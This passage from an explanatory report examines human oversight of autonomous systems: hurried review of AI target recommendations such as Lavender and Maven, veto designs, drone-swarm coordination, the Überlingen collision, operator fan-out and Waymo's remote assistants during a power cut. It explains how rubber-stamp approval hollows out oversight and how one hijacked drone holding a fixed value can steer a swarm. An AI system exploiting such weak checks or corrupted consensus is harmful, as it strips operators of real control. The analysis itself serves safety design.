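The longer review takes one person 83 hours, or more than ten eight-hour shifts. That is 78 hours more than the shorter review, and it prevents 60 more mistakes. This seems like very little extra work when the software is recommending people to kill, though it would be absurd for film recommendations.

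A team could also concentrate on the doubtful cases. If 60 of the 100 errors are among the 200 recommendations in which the software has least confidence, reviewers could spend five minutes on each of those and 20 seconds on the rest. This would take about 21 hours and let 34 errors through. The approach works only if the software is reliably less confident when it is wrong.

More time doesn't guarantee better reviews. A reviewer who sees only the software's summary may learn nothing new after the first 20 seconds. To catch an error, she needs evidence that could contradict the software's recommendation.

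### What officers claimed about Lavender

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) is the best-known account of such a queue. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine and its partner Local Call about Lavender, a system the military used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. They said it rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be a militant, and at its peak marked about 37,000 people as potential targets.

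According to these officers, staff checked a sample of several hundred names about two weeks into the war and found that the system was right about 90% of the time. The army then let officers act on its results without examining the underlying intelligence. For suspected junior militants, officers still had to check that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women. One senior officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human". Permission to bomb still depended on a separate assessment of the expected harm to civilians.

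If this is accurate, the check couldn't catch the most important mistakes, and spending five minutes on it would hardly have helped. Someone listening to a voice may be able to tell that a phone now belongs to a woman, but not that it belongs to the militant's brother or to a civil defence worker whose calls follow a similar pattern.

The 90% figure also applies only to the conditions under which the sample was taken. The senior officer said that on days without enough targets, the army lowered the rating at which a person counted as a target. This would normally increase the share of errors.

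### The Israeli military's reply

The Israeli military (IDF) rejected this account in a statement to *The Guardian*. It said that it uses no AI system to identify terrorists or predict who is one, and that the "system" in question was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that its procedures require an individual assessment of military advantage and expected civilian harm.

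Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the IDF's and the officers' accounts partly compatible. Both describe software that gathers information before a person makes a decision. The IDF's statement about analysts concerns what its directives require, while the officers described what they said people did. These accounts could both be true if the directives require an independent examination and staff spend 20 seconds on it.

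The accounts conflict over what the software was for. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said the military had used it in 2021, and that people still made the final decisions. The lecture counts against the claim that the military has no such software, but it doesn't show how carefully anyone reviewed the results in 2023, and the evidence for the 20-second checks is still the officers' testimony.

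*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that reviews might have been so short because of automation bias, pressure to produce targets and tired analysts. *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*, an article in The Conversation, repeats an earlier report's quote from another Israeli officer, who said that having a person review every target was "not feasible at all".

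Whether that is true depends on how long each review takes. Twenty analysts working ten hours a day could spend five minutes on each of 37,000 names in about 15 days. At three hours per name, they would need a year and a half. The army could also have produced fewer targets.

### Targeting in the 2026 war with Iran

The United States used AI on a larger scale when it and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Its forces used the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform that runs on Palantir software. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) cites *The Washington Post*, which gave the same first-day figure and credited it partly to AI.

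A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. Reviewers may have had longer for each target, because many people can work in parallel and planners may have prepared many targets before the war. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed but that the people behind them might be unable to keep up.

On the first day, a strike hit a school in the town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and saw grounds to believe the US airstrike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The article also cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. The Pentagon hadn't published its inquiry by then, so AI's part in the strike was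 still unresolved.

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reported in September that the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility but had tightened its targeting procedures and was using more AI to verify intelligence. A second program might catch errors that tired people miss, but it would help much less if it relied on the same outdated or mistaken records as the first.

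There is good evidence that AI helped US forces strike far more targets than they otherwise might have, but much less evidence about individual decisions. Even if Petraeus is right that a person approved the Minab strike, the public doesn't know what that person saw or how long the review took. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, Livingstone (2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) argues that analysts have to know when to question a machine's recommendations.

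### The military case for vetoes and advance limits

The best argument for veto designs is defence against large attacks, which could overwhelm operators who insisted on approving each shot. Hawley criticises Patriot but thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary against many ballistic missiles at once. Amoroso and Tamburrini, who generally want strict human control, would also allow veto designs for systems that defend sites or vehicles with people in them. Their examples include the US Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome.

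Automatic fire is easier to justify in these systems because an incoming rocket has no one on board, moves unlike most other objects, and may kill people within seconds if it isn't stopped. Limits set in advance can restrict automatic fire to such objects and require approval for everything else. But the battery that shot down the F/A-18 was firing automatically at what it had registered as a ballistic missile. A limit on target type protects friendly aircraft only as well as the sensors can distinguish them from missiles.

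Advance limits also still work under jamming, when nobody can approve or veto anything. A person on the scene isn't always a better judge. The senior officer who described Lavender said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He was right that grief can distort judgement, but a system with a 10% error rate still makes many mistakes.

The argument from speed is much weaker for a planned attack on a house than for defence against a weapon approaching at 900 metres per second. There can be some urgency, because a suspected militant may leave the house, but much of the pressure that officers who used Lavender described came from commanders who wanted more targets.

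### When approval is only nominal

Boulanin and colleagues point out that a weapon that formally requires human approval is really an autonomous weapon if people merely rubber-stamp its choices. Hawley similarly complains that developers treat the US requirement for "positive human control" over air defences as satisfied by little more than "a warm body" at the console.

Nominal human approval may be worse in one respect than a design that openly lets the machine act unless someone vetoes it. Commanders have a reason to restrict where and when they use a machine that everyone knows acts by itself, but they may relax those limits if a person appears to approve each action. The blame for a mistake may then fall on a reviewer who had almost no chance of preventing it.

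Requiring approval has advantages even when reviews are hurried. The machine does nothing if the reviewer is absent or the link fails. In the invented queue above, 20-second reviews stopped 30 mistaken actions out of 100. Those reviews were useful, but it would be misleading to describe the remaining 70 as the result of careful human decisions. AI software agents that constantly ask their users for permission can lead to the same hurried approval.

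Organisations can check whether human review is catching errors by counting how often reviewers reject a recommendation. If software makes 100 errors in 1,000 recommendations and the reviewers reject only 10, they have caught at most 10 of the errors, however long they spent on each review.

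## How autonomous machines communicate with one another

An operator can approve or veto only the decisions she is shown. When several machines share a job, they make many of the decisions by exchanging messages with one another. For example, they may decide which drone inspects which object, or which of two aircraft climbs and which descends. Engineers call a large group of machines that coordinate mainly this way a swarm.

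### What the messages contain

Suppose a group of small drones takes over the coastal search. Most of their messages are of four types:

| Type | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Drone B: 400 m north of the pier, 60 m up | Keeping apart |
| Intention | Drone B: turning east in five seconds | Planning around one another |
| Observation | Object 4: warm, 70% likely to be a swimmer | Combining what the drones have detected |
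| Task bid | Drone B: two minutes from object 4 | Dividing the work |

Each message also carries the sender's identity and the time. The time matters because a drone flying at 20 metres a second moves 40 metres in two seconds, so the others have to correct an old position or ignore it. Sharing intentions is useful because two drones turning towards the same gap may still be far enough apart that their positions alone look safe.

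Drones tend to exchange conclusions instead of pictures because short messages need much less bandwidth than video. A drone that receives "70% likely to be a swimmer" usually cannot check whether the object was a seal.

### A central coordinator or direct exchange

With central coordination, every machine reports to one computer, which works out a plan and sends orders back. That computer has all the data, so it can look for the best plan for the whole group. The operator can also monitor the group and stop it from one place. But if the computer fails or an enemy jams its link, the whole group loses its plan.

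Alternatively, each machine can exchange messages only with its neighbours, the machines it has a direct link to. The group can then keep working after losing any one machine, but no machine has complete information, and updates have to pass from neighbour to neighbour.

The number of messages also depends on which machines exchange them. If 100 drones each send a report to a coordinator and get an order back, the total is 200 messages per round. If each drone sends a separate message to each of four neighbours, the total is 400, and if each sends one to every other drone, it is 9,900.

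Stopping the group is harder without a coordinator. Suppose ten drones fly in a line, each takes half a second to pass a message to the next, and the operator's console reaches only the nearest drone. The farthest drone receives a stop order 4.5 seconds after the nearest one does, and by then it has flown another 90 metres.

Many designs mix the two approaches. A person or a central computer sets the area and the goal, and the machines settle the details among themselves.

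### Agreement by averaging

Suppose three drones, A, B and C, each estimate how many metres a swimmer is from a buoy. They get 10, 20 and 60, and they need one figure to act on. A simple rule lets them find it without a coordinator. In each round, every drone adds to its own value a fixed fraction, *f*, of the sum of its differences from its neighbours:

new value = own value + *f* × sum of (neighbour's value − own value)

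The drones are in a line, so A and C each exchange messages only with B. With *f* = 0.25, the first round gives:

- A: 10 + 0.25 × (20 − 10) = 12.5
- B: 20 + 0.25 × [(10 − 20) + (60 − 20)] = 27.5
- C: 60 + 0.25 × (20 − 60) = 50

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 50 |
| 2 | 16.3 | 29.4 | 44.4 |
| 5 | 24.1 | 30.0 | 35.9 |
| 10 | 28.6 | 30.0 | 31.4 |

All three values approach 30, the average of the starting estimates. Each exchange raises one drone's value by as much as it lowers its neighbour's, so the total stays at 90. A and C end up with the average even though they never exchange messages directly.

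Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, give conditions that guarantee this result. The network has to be connected, so that information from any machine can reach every other one through some chain of links. The fraction has to be greater than 0 and less than 1 divided by the largest number of neighbours any machine has. B has two neighbours, so *f* must be below 0.5. (If some links work in only one direction, the machines may still agree, but on a weighted average.)

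If the fraction is too large, the drones overshoot. With *f* = 1, the values go from 10, 20 and 60 to 20, 50 and 20, then to 50, −10 and 50, and the swings keep growing. The limit is stricter than this line of drones needs, since any fraction below two-thirds works here, but a designer can calculate it from the largest number of neighbours any drone has, without knowing the whole network.

A later note, *On graph theoretic results underlying the analysis of consensus in multi-agent systems*, corrects what it calls a "pretty serious mistake" in the 2007 article. The three-drone example doesn't depend on the article, because anyone can check it by hand.

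How quickly the machines agree depends on the pattern of links. Olfati-Saber and colleagues measure this using algebraic connectivity, which is zero for a disconnected network and 1 for the line of three. In each round, the disagreement shrinks to at most 1 − *f* × (algebraic connectivity) of its previous size, which here is 0.75. A few long-distance links can make agreement much faster. In a network of 1,000 machines with ten neighbours each, rewiring links at random can raise algebraic connectivity by a factor of more than 1,500 compared with linking only the nearest machines. Small drones with weak radios may not be able to form these long-distance links.

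*Collective Group Behavior Through Local Interaction* (Ren, Beard and Atkins, 2007) lists uses of such rules, including meeting at one point, flying in formation and combining sensor data. For a formation, designers subtract the desired spacing from each difference in position, so the drones settle at set distances from one another instead of in the same place.

### When a link fails

If the link between B and C fails before the first round, A and B can exchange values only with each other, so their values move to 12.5 and 17.5 and then settle on 15. C has no neighbours and stays at 60. The average of the three is still 30, but none of the drones has that value.

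The values held by drones A and B do not show that anything is wrong, because each drone's estimate matches its neighbour's exactly, as it would if all three had agreed. An operator whose console is linked to A would see a firm figure of 15, and if she pressed "stop", C would never receive the order. Her screen should therefore show how many drones contributed to the figure and when each last reported.

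### Dividing work by bidding

Machines can agree on quantities such as a position or a speed by averaging, but they commonly use an auction to decide which machine does which task. Averaging doesn't work for assigning tasks because a drone sent to the midpoint between two objects a kilometre apart would reach neither.

Reid Smith's contract net (1980) is the classic method for machines to assign tasks by auction. A machine with a task to assign, called the manager, announces the task, who is eligible, and a deadline for bids. The others work out how well they could do it and send bids. The manager awards the task to the best bidder, which carries it out and reports back. The winner can also split the task and become a manager for the parts. No machine is permanently in charge, but each auction depends on its manager, and a task can be lost if that machine fails.

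In a consensus-based auction, machines divide tasks among themselves without a manager. In the method that Han-Lim Choi, Luc Brunet and Jonathan How published in 2009, each machine bids for the task it can do best, then exchanges lists of the highest known bids with its neighbours. A machine that finds it has been outbid gives up the task and bids for another.

For example, drones A and B have found two warm objects, X and Y. A drone's bid is 10 minus its flight time in minutes:

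| | Object X | Object Y |
|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 8 (2 minutes) | 7 (3 minutes) |
| Drone B | 6 (4 minutes) | 1 (9 minutes) |

1. Both drones bid for X, A with 8 and B with 6.
2. They exchange bids. B's is lower, so B gives up X.
3. B bids 1 for Y, and nobody offers more.

A flies to X and B to Y, for a total score of 9. A coordinator with all four numbers would have sent A to Y and B to X, for a total of 13, and the drones would have reached both objects within four minutes instead of nine. Choi and his colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about how tasks are scored, their auction always achieves at least half the best possible total. That guarantee may be too weak for a swimmer waiting at Y, but the method produces a plan without a coordinator and can run again if a drone drops out.

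If drones A and B can't exchange bids at all, both fly to object X. An operator who sees them both circling it may suspect a software fault when the cause is a broken communication link.

### How false data spread

Under the averaging rule, a single wrong estimate has a limited effect on the result. If C's estimate was 60 metres but should have been 15, the 45-metre error moves the average of three drones by 15 metres. With 100 drones, it would move the average by less than half a metre.

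A value that never changes is much worse. Suppose a fault keeps C's estimate at 60 while A and B continue to follow the rule. After ten rounds A is at about 40 and B at about 48, and eventually both settle on 60. Olfati-Saber and colleagues point out that if one machine keeps its value fixed, all the others will end up agreeing with it. Adding more machines slows this but doesn't prevent it. Designers sometimes use this effect to let a leader steer the group, but an attacker who takes over one drone can use it too.

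Auctions do not average bids, so correct bids do not offset a wrong one. If a fault makes one drone bid 100 for every object, it wins each auction it enters, and the other drones stay away from objects they could have reached.

Correct data can also mislead if machines count them twice. Suppose C initially considers an object equally likely to be a swimmer or a seal. A sends C its estimate of a 70% chance that it is a swimmer, and B passes on the same estimate. If C treats these as two independent sightings, the odds of a swimmer become 7/3 × 7/3, or about 5.4 to 1, a probability of 84%. The operator's screen might then show two drones confirming a swimmer that only one camera had detected.

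To guard against this, designers can label each observation with its original source. They can also have each machine discard its neighbours' most extreme values before averaging. The second method requires enough working neighbours to outnumber the faulty one, which A doesn't have in a line of three, and it may discard a correct report from the only drone with a clear view.

The shooting-down of Iran Air Flight 655 may have involved similar confusion, over a track number that changed when two ships' computers exchanged data.

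### How two aircraft choose opposite manoeuvres

Averaging and auctions can take many rounds of communication. Two airliners approaching each other may have less than a minute to coordinate, and they need to choose different directions.

Large airliners carry a collision-avoidance unit, usually a system called TCAS. It first warns the crew of nearby traffic. If the danger grows, it issues a "resolution advisory", an instruction such as "climb" or "descend", which the pilots normally carry out by hand. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), from the European air-traffic organisation, explains how two units coordinate:

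1. Before choosing a direction, each unit checks whether it has received a restriction from the other aircraft, such as "do not pass above".
2. If it has, it chooses the direction that complies, which in this case is down.
3. If it hasn't, it chooses the direction that best suits the two flight paths and sends the other aircraft the matching restriction.
4. Each unit repeats its restriction at least once a second for as long as the danger lasts.

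Usually one unit detects the danger slightly earlier and chooses first. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the unit with the higher identification number reverses its choice. The number is unrelated to which aircraft is better placed to climb, but a fixed rule resolves the conflict immediately.

The units are designed to operate independently of air traffic controllers' orders, so that this last safeguard still works when the people and computers on the ground have made a mistake. In 2002, however, controllers were not automatically sent the units' outputs.

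### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were flying at about 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany, on paths that crossed at right angles. An air traffic control centre in Zurich was controlling both. The times below are from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigation agency.

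| Seconds before impact | Controller | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | | Traffic warning | Traffic warning |
| 43 | Orders the Tupolev to descend | Crew prepares to descend | |
| 36 | Finishes the order | Starts down; advisory to climb | Advisory to descend, which the captain follows |
| 29 | Repeats the order | Acknowledges it and keeps descending | Descending |
| 22 | | Descending | Advisory to descend faster |
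| 13 | Misses the Boeing's report | Descending | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" |
| 8 | | Advisory to climb faster | Descending |
| 0 | | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

The units had coordinated correctly. The Boeing was about 50 feet lower, so its advisory was to descend and the Tupolev's was to climb. A copilot on the Tupolev, who had no official duties on that flight, pointed out the advisory to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down.

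Either the controller's plan or the machines' plan would probably have worked alone. The Tupolev was about 1,100 feet below its cruising height at impact, so it would have passed well underneath the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. If both crews had followed their advisories, the aircraft would have moved apart. They collided because one crew followed the controller while the other followed its advisory.

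The controller didn't know that TCAS had given the crews a second plan. TCAS didn't notify the ground automatically, so he depended on a radio call, which came 23 seconds after the advisory and overlapped with another aircraft's message. His radar couldn't replace the call because it refreshed only every 12 seconds. It first showed the Boeing's descent eight seconds before the collision, and by then he was dealing with a delayed Airbus on another screen.

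He was also covering two workstations alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. The visual conflict alert and the main telephone lines were off for maintenance. A controller in Karlsruhe received an alert about two minutes before the collision and tried to warn Zurich by phone, but couldn't get through.

The investigators named two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew manoeuvred against its advisory. They also blamed the staffing and the contradictory rules. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory but also described obeying controllers as one of the most important ways to avoid a collision.

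The software also contributed. TCAS could reverse a pair of advisories when one crew flew the wrong way, but only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction. These two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other as they descended, so TCAS did not reverse the advisories. Engineers later added a rule for such cases.

### Settling who has priority

In a similar case before Überlingen, two Japan Airlines jets narrowly missed each other in January 2001 after one crew followed a controller's order to descend instead of an advisory to climb.

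The main remedy was to make clear that crews must follow an advisory even against a controller's instructions. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, stressed this in an August 2002 letter to governments, *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002). Today's British rule, UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires the same unless following the advisory would endanger the aircraft. Controllers are therefore out of the loop for these manoeuvres. This is reasonable because the units exchange fresh data every second, while a controller may be looking at a picture 12 seconds old.

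The BFU also wanted controllers to receive advisories automatically. In November 2003, researchers showed them to 30 controllers from ten European centres, and most saw clear benefits, according to EUROCONTROL's *RADE-1 Experimental Report* (2009). Their opinion is useful, but it isn't evidence of fewer accidents. SESAR JU's *Display and use of ACAS resolution advisory downlink* (2014) reports that later simulations in Germany found the idea feasible but didn't settle what procedure to use or how much safety it would add. The simulators couldn't reproduce realistic advisories.

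It is hard to say whether such a display would have prevented the Überlingen collision. The advisories came as the controller finished his first order, so a prompt notice could have stopped him from repeating it seven seconds later, and he might have told the Tupolev to climb instead. But nobody noticed the audible conflict alarm that sounded in the control room.

A person can't supervise a decision made in messages she doesn't see, but she doesn't need to see every message. The Zurich controller didn't need the restrictions repeated every second, but he badly needed to know that the Boeing was descending and the Tupolev was supposed to climb. Similarly, the operator of a search group needs to see which drone has claimed which object and which drones have lost contact. She doesn't need to see the bids.

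### Swarm trials in 2025 and 2026

Machines can fly together without being a swarm. The group of Russian drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 can't have coordinated by radio, because none of them was transmitting. Drones in a light show mostly follow paths that a central computer calculated beforehand.

Large numbers aren't new either. In October 2016, US Navy fighters released 103 small Perdix drones that adjusted their formation by exchanging messages. The groups that people use in combat have been much smaller. In September 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* described Ukrainian units using software from the company Swarmer, usually with three drones and at most eight, though the company had tested 25. People chose the target area and authorised the attack, and the drones settled among themselves when each would strike. In such a system a person is in the loop for the attack as a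 whole but out of it for the order and timing of the strikes. (Which rules apply to a weapon of this kind is a separate matter.)

Sweden showed a reconnaissance drone swarm in January 2025. *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes a video in which ten quadcopters take off together and relay footage from above snowy forests to operators on the ground, who still have to make use of it.

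Several companies tested the coordination itself in 2026:

- Leonardo and Baykar completed the initial phase of live flights for K-SWARM, a programme to coordinate crewed and uncrewed aircraft, according to Singsit (2026), in *Leonardo and Baykar complete first K-SWARM live flight tests in Türkiye*.
- L3Harris and Shield AI flew a system whose name stands for "Distributed Spectrum Collaboration and Operations" for the first time, as Singsit (2026), in *L3Harris and Shield AI complete first autonomous DiSCO EW drone flight*, reports. It is designed for electronic warfare, which includes jamming and detecting radio signals.
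- Airbus presented software that lets several drones share one AI in real time, according to Boero (2026), in *Bluffant, Airbus a fait voler des drones autonomes*.

These projects remove people to different extents. K-SWARM is designed to include crewed aircraft, and the air and surface drones in the Royal Navy's test also worked alongside conventional ships and aircraft, according to Naval Today's *Royal Navy tests drone armada concept* (2026). Thales aims for a group of drones that work together under a single operator, according to Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*. This raises the question of how many machines one person can supervise.

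A person can also contribute before the flight. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports on a single Swedish drone that chose a target and bombed it but relied on a map that a person had drawn. In a swarm, a mistake on such a map could mislead every drone at once, and no disagreement among them would reveal it.

China's state television broadcast a full demonstration of the Atlas swarm system in March 2026, with a launch vehicle, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. Liang (2026) reports in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* that a research institute of the state-owned electronics company CETC later warned against being impressed by hundreds of drones flying together. The institute wants evaluators to look at abilities such as survival, situational awareness and decision-making.

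The warning is sensible, especially from an organisation with an interest in promoting the technology. A successful flight with every link working shows that the machines can coordinate in good conditions. To find out whether anyone should rely on them, testers would need to cut links, remove machines and feed in a false position, then check whether the operator notices.

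## How many machines one person can supervise

Fan-out is the number of machines one person can supervise without performance falling. It depends mainly on how often the machines need the operator's help and how long each one keeps her busy. An operator watching one drone will probably notice when its link fails, but if she is watching twenty, she may be helping a different one at that moment.

### Calculating fan-out

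Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long the robot performs acceptably without human attention. Interaction time is how long each intervention takes, including the time to understand the problem.

Suppose a search drone can fly for 60 seconds before it needs the operator, and each intervention takes 15 seconds. After helping one drone, she has 60 seconds before it needs her again, and in that time she can help four others. She can therefore supervise five:

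fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 60/15 + 1 = 5

This assumes that she turns to each drone at exactly the right moment and never rests. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that machines spend waiting for help. If each drone waits 15 seconds per intervention, the result drops to three:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1 = 60/(15 + 15) + 1 = 3

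A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs her. The correction is fairly rough in the first case, because the formula already counts the time she spends on the other drone. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not an exact prediction.

The operator's workload is another reason to assign her fewer than five drones. Earlier studies found that operators perform significantly worse when they are busy more than 70% of the time. Each drone takes 15 of every 75 seconds, or 20% of the operator's time. Three drones keep her busy 60% of the time and four 80%, so the 70% threshold also gives a limit of three.

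### Experiments with simulated robots and aircraft

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, instead divided a robot's activity time by the interaction time, without adding one. Activity time runs from an order until the robot stops making progress or receives a new order. The two formulas give the same result if a machine keeps working while someone helps it, as a car does while its driver steers. If the drones in the example had to hover during each intervention, only four would be working at any moment.

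Groups of eight people raced for cash prizes to find ten targets in simulated mazes. Each person had 18 robots available, far more than anyone was likely to need, and the researchers measured how many were active on average.

| Type of robot | Many obstacles | Fewer obstacles | Many obstacles, smaller display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at any obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Bounces off and tries again | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
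| Plans a route around nearby obstacles | 5.1 | 9.1 | 4.0 |

Better software made the largest difference, but a display that forced people to scroll also reduced fan-out.

Nobody can directly measure how long a person spends thinking about a robot, so Olsen and Wood calculated the interaction time from the formula. If the formula is right, this time should stay constant across robots with the same controls. It did in the first two conditions, but with the smaller display or with very fast robots, it changed for the simplest type of robot, which people could barely keep moving one at a time. The formula therefore seems useful for comparing designs but unreliable when fan-out is close to one.

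The researchers first tried to measure neglect time by letting robots run alone until they got stuck. The figures were too high because real users saw trouble coming and stepped in early, or distrusted the robot and gave it short orders. A robot's fan-out therefore depends on its users' confidence as well as on its software.

Cummings and Mitchell tested 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience. Each supervised four simulated aircraft attacking air defences. The software's help ranged from a table of times to a veto design, which armed and fired after a 30-second countdown unless the operator objected. On average, aircraft waited 264 seconds because the operator hadn't noticed a problem and 35 seconds because the operator was busy with another aircraft. Including this waiting time reduced the predicted fan-out, the number of aircraft one person can supervise, by 36% with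 the veto design and by up to 67% with the other designs.

One version of the software highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule. It did badly under heavy workload because people became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked aircraft that needed attention.

Only three people used each version, so the comparisons between versions are weak. The experiment measured how much time operators lost, but because everyone had exactly four aircraft, it couldn't confirm that they would have coped with the lower number.

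### Remote advice and remote driving

Driverless-car companies appear to have far exceeded these numbers. Waymo reported in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 cars per person.

The ratio is possible because Waymo's assistants neither drive the cars nor watch them. When it is unclear how a car should proceed, for example around an obstacle, the car sends a request for advice. An available assistant answers, usually within seconds, and is then free to help another car. The car can reject the advice, and it often resolves the problem before anyone replies. About half of the assistants work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The typical one-way delay is 150 milliseconds to US centres and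 250 milliseconds to those abroad. This delay matters less for advice than it would for steering, because the car controls its own movements while it waits.

In remote driving, a person steers and brakes over the link. This takes all of her attention, so her fan-out is one. Tesla told Senator Edward Markey in March 2026 that its staff may drive a car remotely as a last resort. They can take over only at 2 mph or less and can't exceed 10 mph. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told him that its staff can't drive the trucks remotely. If nobody answers a request from a truck, the truck is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as leaving the freeway.

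The boundary isn't perfectly sharp. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph. In February the company said it had used the tool only in training.

Bad advice can also be dangerous. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with the bus's stop sign extended, after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. Companies say their cars ignore unsafe advice. This works if the car's sensors detect the danger, but a car that requests help because its software is uncertain may have little basis for rejecting the answer.

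All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their staff step in, so outsiders can't calculate fan-out from neglect and interaction times. Waymo says its cars need help less often per mile as the software improves. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) put the fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in October. If only 70 assistants were still on duty, each would have had 57 to 64 cars, but Waymo may well have hired more.

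### When machines need help together

The fan-out formula assumes that machines need help at different times. If a gust of wind disturbs all five search drones at once, the operator helps the first immediately and the last after 60 seconds. The fifth drone could crash into the sea during that wait, even if her average workload over the day is unchanged.

A shared pool of operators can handle a few machines needing help at the same time if some of the operators are free. In a study that combined an experiment with a simulation, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found evidence that operators who share robots may be more effective when they work below their maximum capacity. But a pool large enough for chance overlaps can still be much too small when one event affects hundreds of machines.

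On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that they should proceed. This is an approval design, so a car that gets no answer waits. Waiting is cautious for a single car but works poorly across a whole fleet, because each stopped car can block a junction.

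Waymo's first account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some of the delayed answers added to congestion. In a later filing to California's regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that lights began to fail around noon without causing the cars notable trouble. Requests rose far above their usual level at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its service at 5:55 p.m.

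Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, including ordinary traffic.

A rough calculation shows how a pool of this size can run out. Suppose an answer takes 20 seconds. An assistant responsible for 43 cars can keep up if each car asks about once every 14 minutes. If cars on dark streets ask every two minutes, she can handle only six. Four hundred such cars would need 67 assistants, nearly everyone on duty worldwide in February. (The 20 seconds, the two minutes and the 400 cars are assumptions.)

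Delays can cause further delays. Stanford CIS, a law-school research centre, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff might need to free the car at the front first, which is difficult if the system treats each request for help as a separate problem.

### What the city and other critics wanted

The city's emergency dispatchers also had to wait. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services that took more than two and a half hours in total, most of it spent on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others blocked fire crews and public transport.

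The agency identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It acknowledges that its records can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. He also wants regulators to require proof that companies could handle an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). An earthquake could also break the command links, and more assistants wouldn't help cars that can't reach them. The December power cut disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

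San Francisco asked for mandatory emergency plans, joint exercises and data on where cars had stopped. At a hearing in March 2026, city supervisors questioned whether 70 assistants were enough. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo apologised and said it had improved its ability to add staff during major incidents, but couldn't say how many people it had hired for this.

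Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests its cars send. It added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights, and staff can now mark a whole region as having a power cut. Cars in that region then don't need to request help at each dark light, as the company's Chinmay Jain explained in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This is probably better than keeping a large reserve of assistants, since one message replaces thousands of almost identical answers. But somebody has to recognise the type of emergency and have a suitable message ready.

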